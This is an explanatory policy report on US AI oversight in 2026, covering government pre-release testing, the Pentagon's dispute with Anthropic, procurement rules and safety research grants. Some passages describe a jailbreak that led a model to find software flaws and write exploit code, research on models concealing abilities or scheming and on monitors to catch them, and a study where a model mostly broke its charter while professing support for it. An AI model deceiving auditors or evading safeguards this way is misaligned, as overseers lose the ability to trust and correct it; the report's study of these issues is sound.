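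Under the order, the window ends when the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*, although press reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then gave partners another 30, officials would have the model 60 days before the public did. But 30 days is a maximum, so handing over a model one day before partners got it would also fit the wording. Even 30 days is short for the kind of work that Anthropic found most useful, in which testers came back repeatedly and built up knowledge of a system. CAISI's own agreements are better suited to that kind of work.

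The order also covers fewer risks than CAISI's testing does. Its threshold concerns only cyber abilities, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make a pathogen would therefore fall outside the new framework.

If a cyber benchmark is published, developers could train their models to do well on it, and attackers could learn from the questions. But when the benchmark is secret, rivals don't know what the government tested, so hearing that a model went through the process does little to reassure them.

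The case for hiding the framework itself is weaker, because the order does not classify it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Asked about publication, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies went to Washington the next day to review the text. In Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

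### Which companies have joined

The companies with CAISI agreements are not quite the same as those at the August meetings.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI by May 2026 | Reported at the August meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes, since 2024 | yes |
| OpenAI | yes, since 2024 | yes |
| Google | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes |
| xAI | yes | not named |
| Meta | not named | yes |
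| Nvidia | not named | yes |

Attending a meeting is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to hand over a model. An article carried by AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes all the companies in the last column except xAI as "taking part in the process". But the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The CAISI column is therefore stronger evidence of which companies have agreed to take part.

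It is equally hard to say which models have been through the new process. Forlini lists several that the government reviewed in June and July, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, but all of those reviews came before the framework was finished. Because the framework's text is secret, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a later review took place under it or under a CAISI agreement.

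### How the government delayed two releases

Both of the best-known reviews that summer delayed a product, but neither delay came from CAISI's own powers.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

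The government imposed the controls because Amazon reported that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It adds that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which by its own count blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

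According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's public reports were on hold, so readers got this assessment from the company whose safeguards had been tested. CAISI's reported approval of the old safeguards also suggests that its tests were not the reason for the ban.

OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 after two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, before the public release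 on 9 July.

Officials described these events inconsistently. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, when a source said that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The text of the order supports the official's statement, since nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Still, even if a company could call compliance voluntary, refusing must have looked risky, because OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost two products to a government order. OpenAI complied, but said that it did not want this kind of process to become the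 long-term default.

### Does an invited tester go easy?

A tester that depends on invitations has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes the results can stop inviting it. How strong that reason is depends on what the tester wants to say.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer values a government's expertise at $20 million per model and its endorsement at $10 million, while a delay costs $100 million. If the developer would follow any advice to delay, it gains from testing only if it expects that advice for fewer than three models in ten. If four in ten deserve a delay, a tester that always says so will lose access. To keep access, it must withhold that advice for at least one model in ten. Flaws that cost $1 million to fix don't create this problem, because the tester could report one in every model and still leave the developer $29 million better off per model.

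Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that compulsion would either lose the government this cooperation or require powers it doesn't have. Anthropic's account supports the first claim. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it could not easily make engineers talk frankly with the testers every day or point out weaknesses they already know about. The political situation gives some support to the second claim. Around the time of the June order, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight government overreach, as the law firm King & Spalding notes. As of May 2026, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and bills to give it that standing had not passed.

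The export controls are evidence against both parts. The government already had the power to take a frontier model off the market, and Anthropic responded by offering more cooperation. It promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. In the invented example, if turning the testers away had an expected cost of $40 million, the developer would tolerate advice to delay up to seven in ten of its models.

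Export controls are poorly suited to this job, however. They let the government ban foreigners from using a model, but don't give it the right to inspect the model or require a particular repair. There was also no public standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify them. After 18 days under the controls, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

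On balance, the record supports the objection when a finding would make the developer give up a launch, and the reply when the developer can fix the problem at modest cost. The testers of Anthropic's classifiers were tough, building attacks tailored to its defences. But neither institute is known to have stopped a release on its own authority, and the June delays came from officials who could threaten worse consequences than a bad report.

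The record also suggests a danger that the objection misses, which is pressure from CAISI's own government. The known order to stop publishing came from that government, while OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In April 2026 the administration had pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned within months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which some people thought might bring the centre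 more prominence and money.

The centre has kept working, and in October it joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. The guidance drew partly on the centre's tests of frontier models, so its private findings can still reach developers it has never tested. A legal right to examine models would make the centre less dependent on developers' goodwill. Protecting it from the White House would take separate measures, such as a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation.

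## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the power of the buyer

In February 2026, the Trump administration used its position as a customer to try to change Anthropic's behaviour, less than four months before it imposed export controls on the company's models. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic insisted on two limits, and the government responded by telling every federal agency and military contractor to stop dealing with the company. The case shows how much pressure a large buyer can apply, although this buyer wanted fewer restrictions.

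### How a buyer steers a supplier

A government's influence starts before any sale, because it decides who is eligible to sell to it. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the top-secret clearance it needed to support classified projects. Claude also needed authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. A company that wants government contracts like these has to pay for the security before it has any promise of a sale.

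The buyer can also ask for evidence. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and a purchasing agency could also require developers to submit their own test results with their bids. Contract clauses set what each side may do after signing, and can restrict the buyer as well as the developer, as Anthropic's usage policy did.

If the relationship fails, the government can terminate the contract or, for serious misconduct, debar the company from federal work. Debarment normally requires notice and a chance to respond. It also restricts the company's work for other federal contractors, which generally may not give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000.

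Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Suppose a vendor certifies that it tested a model for dangerous cyber abilities but never ran the tests, and the government loses $10 million as a result. The vendor could owe $30 million, and an engineer who sued could receive at least $4.5 million. The reward gives people who know about a breach a reason to reveal it, so the government doesn't have to rely on inspectors alone.

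The Act works only if the contract is precise. A false statement has to matter to the government's decision to pay, and a court has to be able to tell that it was false. "Our safeguards are robust" is nearly impossible to disprove, while "the model refused 95 per cent of the requests in this test set" is easy to check.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans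 and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

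Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the designation treats a company as a danger to national security and the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to it.

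Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours.

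Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, afterwards wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Pentagon regulations required the assessment to come from the department's intelligence under secretary, who was not a party to the negotiations. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying they were "very close".

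According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), Hegseth had based one designation on section 3252 of the defence code and the other on section 4713 of the public contracts code. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of the Washington case.

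| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| **What Anthropic challenged** | Section 3252 designation, and Trump's and Hegseth's public orders | Section 4713 designation |
| **First ruling** | 26 March: judge blocks the measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

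### The government's case

Much of the government's argument is about who should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

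As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operations beyond its usage policy. An exception on request is also looser than a flat prohibition. But the arrangement would have required the Pentagon to call a company during a military emergency, which a defence department could reasonably reject.

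The government's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied, with evidence that the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, so its case came to depend on whether it could trust Anthropic.

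To justify its distrust, the government cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, its increasingly hostile statements in the press, and two incidents. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the refusals. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

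At the appeals court's May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that a model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern about the opacity of AI models is a reason to test every vendor's models carefully, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon should exclude only one vendor.

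### Anthropic's case

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could therefore resolve his objection to autonomous weapons but might make the one about surveillance more pressing.

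The promise to stay within the law addresses neither concern. An unreliable weapon can be legal, and the concern about surveillance is that the law has gaps. The Pentagon could reply that Congress should fill those gaps, and that a company's view of what the law should be has no democratic mandate. But Anthropic was not trying to stop the use of other companies' models, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

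In court, Anthropic argued that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly about AI safety, had given it no chance to respond, and had misused laws against sabotage. The same two limits had been in force while the Pentagon vetted the company, awarded it the contract and praised Claude's performance.

### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Lin accepted all three arguments. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government's statements tied the punishment to the company's public criticism. The statute requires that less intrusive measures be unavailable. Hegseth had asserted this, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered such measures. She ruled the government's measures illegal but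 left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

The Washington case concerned different wording, in Section 4713, which covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, motive does not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as observing that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude. The judges concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear further restrictions on tasks it considers necessary and contractually authorised. They accepted that the company may have "noble intentions" and said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

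The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement, because the majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, which Lin had accepted on very similar facts. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading of "manipulate", each of them could become a supply chain risk as soon as the Pentagon wanted one of the refused tasks. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

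Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, on the limited evidence that the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

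At the start of December 2026, each side had won part of the dispute. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin gave judgment against the broader measures, including the ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors. The government's appeal against her first order, from March, had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

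### The price of saying no

In February 2026, Anthropic put its run rate, meaning current sales projected over a full year, at $14 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million evenly over two years, the contract would have brought in $100 million a year. That is about 0.7 per cent of the run rate, so a threat to cancel the contract was weak.

The designation was a far bigger threat than losing the contract. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars", if they stood. A loss of $2 billion, taken as the low end of that estimate, would be 20 times the contract's yearly value and about 14 per cent of the February run rate. Under the earlier test of cost against benefit and sanction, cancelling the contract would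 have removed a small benefit, while the designation added a very large sanction. Anthropic had every reason to make the harm look large. Lin's March order blocked the measures after less than a month, so nobody could observe their full effect.

Most of the pressure comes from other companies' fear of losing the Pentagon's business. A contractor might earn $500 million a year from the Pentagon and be able to replace Claude for $2 million. It would do better to switch if it saw more than a 0.4 per cent chance that keeping Claude would cost it a year of that revenue. It would probably switch even if its lawyers thought the ban was illegal.

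Customers did react this way before Lin intervened. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a military agency.

The Pentagon's power as a buyer also depends on how much work a ban covers. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on Claude: $1 million under a formal subcontract for a Pentagon system, $2 million on Claude as a general tool for writing Pentagon software, and $7 million on unrelated business. Hegseth's public order threatened all $10 million. But according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said in court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor, which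 would put $1 million at risk. The ruling on section 4713 lets the Pentagon bar Claude from contractors' work for the department, which would cover $3 million.

A company deciding what to do in the first week of March could rely only on the public order. A buyer that announces a sweeping ban can scare away the supplier's customers who could legally have stayed, even if it later narrows the ban in court.

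Anthropic kept both limits despite the pressure, and the Pentagon continued to remove Claude, planning to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. The Pentagon changed suppliers instead, and OpenAI announced its own deal with it within hours of the break. Other developers may have learned to avoid such a dispute. Trade associations and 38 employees of AI companies warned the court that the measures would discourage open debate, but these were predictions from opponents of the measures.

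The government also had less leverage because it needed Anthropic's products, which made it hard to argue that the company was too dangerous to buy from. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

### Rules that tell vendors what to expect

The Pentagon applied most of its pressure in the middle of a negotiation, although the law already offered a more orderly route. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, contrasts the "rarely used" supply chain statute with the ordinary procurement channels through which the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic. A government can also publish its requirements before anyone bids, so that every vendor faces the same conditions and can decide whether to bid.

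In July 2025, Trump signed an order on the large language models that federal agencies buy. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) says the order limits agencies to models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt compliance procedures.

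These criteria have little to do with catastrophic risk. A model could be accurate and politically neutral and still explain how to make a pathogen. Accuracy matters for safety when an agency relies on a model's answers, but neutrality is a political aim. Neutrality is also hard to measure, since people who disagree about politics tend to disagree about what counts as neutral. A vendor might therefore not know whether it had complied, and the government may have trouble proving a false claim.

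The budget office's December 2025 guidance tells agencies to obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user instructions and a way for users to report bad outputs. A buyer worried about safety would want most of these too, but nothing on the list sets a level of safety that the model must reach.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the civilian government, published a draft clause for AI contracts. It would let agencies use a vendor's model for any lawful government purpose, the term Anthropic had just refused. The draft would also stop vendors from training their models on government data, which would protect confidentiality but would not help an agency determine whether a model is dangerous.

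California's purchasing rules come closer to requiring safety evidence. Since 2024 they have required bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell, and agencies to assess its risks before buying. A British government procurement note from the same year offers departments optional questions, mainly for transparency, about whether a bidder used AI to write its bid or will use it to deliver the service.

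| Rule | What it asks for | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Security checks on cloud services | Security |
| July 2025 order | Accurate, objective and neutral models | Neutrality and reliability |
| Budget office guidance | Model documents and a way to report bad outputs | Neutrality and transparency |
| Pentagon memo of January 2026 | Consent to any lawful use | Freedom for the buyer |
| General Services Administration's draft clause | Consent to any lawful use, limits on training with government data | Freedom for the buyer and confidentiality |
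| California's rules | Disclosure by the bidder, risk assessment by the agency | Managing risk |
| British procurement note | Answers about the bidder's use of AI | Transparency |

None of these rules makes a sale depend on a frontier developer's tests for dangerous abilities or on an outside audit of its controls. An agency could add such a condition to a contract without waiting for a licensing law. For example, it could consider only bids that include the details about the auditor that the White House accord leaves out. According to Akin, the action plan that came with the July 2025 order would have NIST publish guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations. Agencies could then check some of what vendors claim.

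### Certificates for private buyers

A bank or hospital group has less expertise than the Pentagon and usually can't test an AI model itself, but it can ask for a certificate. The joint offering from the accountants' institute AICPA and the certifier AIUC suits such buyers because it combines SOC 2, an examination of a vendor's data controls, with quarterly tests of the vendor's AI agents.

A vendor can show the same certificate to many customers. Suppose it costs $300,000 a year and each extra sale brings a profit of $50,000. The vendor gains if the certificate wins it more than six extra sales a year. None of those customers needs to be large, so private buyers can collectively put pressure on vendors without coordinating.

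These buyers still have to check the assessor's expertise and the scope of the assessment, or vendors will choose the cheapest certificate. Desai adds that the assessor needs enough evidence and the freedom to report bad news. She also warns that if assurance becomes too expensive, it will exclude smaller developers. Large companies might welcome that, because it would protect them from competition.

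Even with quarterly tests, a vendor that updates its agent every month may be selling a version the certifier has not tested, so a contract could require a new test after any major change.

The offering also certifies AI agents, while the White House accord calls for audits of frontier developers' own practices. An agent is a product, often built by a smaller company on a frontier developer's model. Tests of the agent can show whether it leaks a customer's data or follows malicious instructions, but they are unlikely to reveal whether the frontier developer guards its weights or monitors its models during training. To check those practices, the agent's builder would have to demand evidence from the developer in turn. The builder may be a small customer, with as little bargaining power as the Pentagon had from the $200 million contract alone.

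### When the buyer does not want more safety

The obvious objection to relying on procurement is that buyers may want something other than safety. The Pentagon used its position as a buyer to demand that Anthropic remove two limits the company considered necessary. Cibralic and colleagues hope that major purchasers will reward developers for managing risk well, but those purchasers can also reward a developer for asking fewer questions about how its systems are used.

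The America First Policy Institute's argument suggests the reply that if elected officials decide what the government buys, pushing suppliers toward what those officials want is how democracy is supposed to work. This is persuasive when the alternative is giving an unelected company executive a veto. It is weaker as a defence of the designation, because Anthropic had offered to leave. An elected government can choose its suppliers without trying to ruin the ones it rejects, and Lin's ruling makes roughly that distinction.

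Buyers have selfish reasons to want safety, but only from harms that fall on them. No army wants a weapon that fires at its own troops, and the Pentagon tested each Claude model before using it. But an agency that uses AI to watch millions of citizens may be pleased with the product, and those citizens are not parties to the contract.

Sellers can also refuse, as Anthropic did. But in the game between Alder and Birch, if Alder refuses to sell without limits and Birch agrees to, Alder loses the sale and the buyer still does what it planned. Refusal protects the public only when the buyer can't get a good enough model elsewhere, or when the other developers keep the same limit.

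Legislators can change what an agency must ask of its suppliers. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which would attach a safety duty to military purchases regardless of what the defence secretary prefers. Such a duty would help most with harms to people outside the agency, since the agency already has its own reasons to insist on secure systems and reliable answers.

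## Paying for safety research and for evaluators

Buyers of AI products have little reason to pay for research that would help every developer's customers, or for a test that might embarrass their own supplier. Governments and philanthropies can fund that work directly. Grants to outside researchers don't impose requirements on frontier developers, but they can increase how many people study a problem and how many are competent to check the developers' claims.

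### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its backers included British and Canadian public research bodies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

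OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in new money, for a total of £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and announced its contribution as $7.5 million.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, or about one in 13. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government. Some of the money does not pass through the UK. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a Canadian programme within the coalition funded two of its researchers' projects.

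The institute has described the £27 million inconsistently. In February it called this the total "available", but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later gave it as the amount awarded to "over 60 projects". If 60 projects shared all of it, the average would be £450,000, within the £50,000 to £1 million range for a single grant. Neither description separates cash from computing time.

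According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, grantees receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. At the end they submit a report, and the project's staff check whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. Acceptable results include papers, code, experiments and prototypes. If a team can't finish, the funders may stop paying and ask for part of the money back. These terms give the institute more control than a donation would, but they are hard on small organisations. A team that costs £30,000 a month has to find at least the first £30,000 itself, which is easy for a university but may be impossible for a new non-profit. The institute allowed one advance payment in exceptional cases.

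According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients own what they invent, and the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and pass it on. The funders decide any limits to publication case by case. A secret result might still help the institute, but it would not help other developers who face the same problem.

### How an agenda moves researchers

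The fund's agenda starts from two questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The institute broke these down into questions for particular disciplines, so that a mathematician or a cognitive scientist could find one to work on without first learning the whole field.

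Applications had to pass five tests: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Relevance meant fitting the project's aims, so an excellent proposal on another subject would fail. Shortlisted applicants then spent several weeks improving their plans with an expert from the institute, and a separate panel judged the revised plans. The agenda therefore influenced who applied, what they proposed and which milestones they had to meet to be paid.

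It attracted researchers established in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't, to AI safety. A September 2026 paper on the same subject, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treats an AI system's ability and alignment as facts hidden from its designer. Its examples include a model that conceals its abilities and a weaker AI that keeps a stronger one in check. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to his department, Management Science and Engineering.

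Even unsuccessful applicants may have shifted their research slightly. At least 740 applications failed, but each applicant had already worked out a research idea that fitted the agenda, and some will pursue it with other funding, though how many is unknown.

Whoever writes the research agenda has considerable influence over what the field counts as progress. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that some topics got more detail because its staff or collaborators had worked on them, and it pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research group Redwood. A Google DeepMind scientist and Redwood's chief executive were among the expert advisers who, the institute says, guide the project's research focus. Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants. That doesn't show that he had any part in the decision, and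 the institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. But in a small field, the experts qualified to set an agenda will often apply for the money themselves or have colleagues who do.

A company's own grants can follow its commercial plans more closely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service, to study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company had recently released two such models. It suggested topics, including how to make these models safer to release, but welcomed other ideas. The suggested topics are worthwhile, but a researcher who thought the company should not release the weights at all would find less encouragement.

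### From the call to a finding

For example, the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The paper addresses the second of the institute's questions, how to build systems that don't attempt harmful actions.

Developers can't show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet. Alignment midtraining is a prominent attempt to address this problem. Developers train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow, after it has learned from ordinary text and before it learns to act as an assistant. They hope it will later apply those principles to cases that its other training never covered.

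Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave each model 8,192 example assignments where both motives led to the same choice. The method initially worked. When the researchers gave the models cases where the motives conflicted, the largest charter-trained model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

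The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit. The same kind of model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In a separate test, the researchers gave models examples of five of the charter's rules and checked whether the models would follow the other two, which appeared only in the documents. The largest model did so 53 per cent of the time, which is better than the 19 per cent for a model that had never read about the charter, but still too low to rely on for safety.

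For an auditor, the most important result is that the version that usually chose profit showed about as much knowledge of the charter, and as much support for it in conversation, as the version that usually obeyed it. An auditor who only asked the models about their principles would have passed both versions.

Baines and colleagues conclude that there is too little public evidence to be confident that midtraining can solve the hardest parts of alignment, though they caution that their methods may differ from those of frontier companies. Still, within 14 months of the fund's launch, a public agenda had helped to produce a specific warning that developers and auditors can use. Because OpenAI and Anthropic had helped to pay for the fund, the warning is also some evidence that their money did not bias the results in their favor. But this is only one paper, and it assessed a general method rather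 than a named company's product.

### Building a supply of auditors

Research grants can produce better tests without producing auditors to run them. The UK's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which came with an innovation fund, is meant to build up the auditing trade itself. The argument for funding new auditors is that they face large costs before they have a client. Suppose a firm must spend £500,000 developing a way to test a developer's controls, and then makes £50,000 on each audit. It needs ten audits to recover its costs. With a £400,000 grant it needs two, so a market with only a few clients becomes worth entering.

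However, the grant doesn't supply the two clients. The White House accord may supply them in the United States, though superficial auditors could still undercut careful ones. A funder could lower this risk by paying for test methods that every auditor can use and every client can read, rather than for one firm's private method.

British subsidy rules can also limit who receives public funding for safety research. The Alignment Project's guidance warned that an organisation selling goods or services in a market might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain kinds of public support over three fiscal years. This limit generally doesn't apply to universities and charities, but it might apply to an auditing company because it sells a service.

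Industry can also pay for evaluators' tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million from the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. One was Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their users. Its project was to build monitors that detect an AI agent's scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) without examining the model's inner workings. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of agents. These topics mostly concern what AI systems do. A proposal to examine whether a company's managers had overruled its safety team would not obviously fit any of them.

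### Who pays the evaluator

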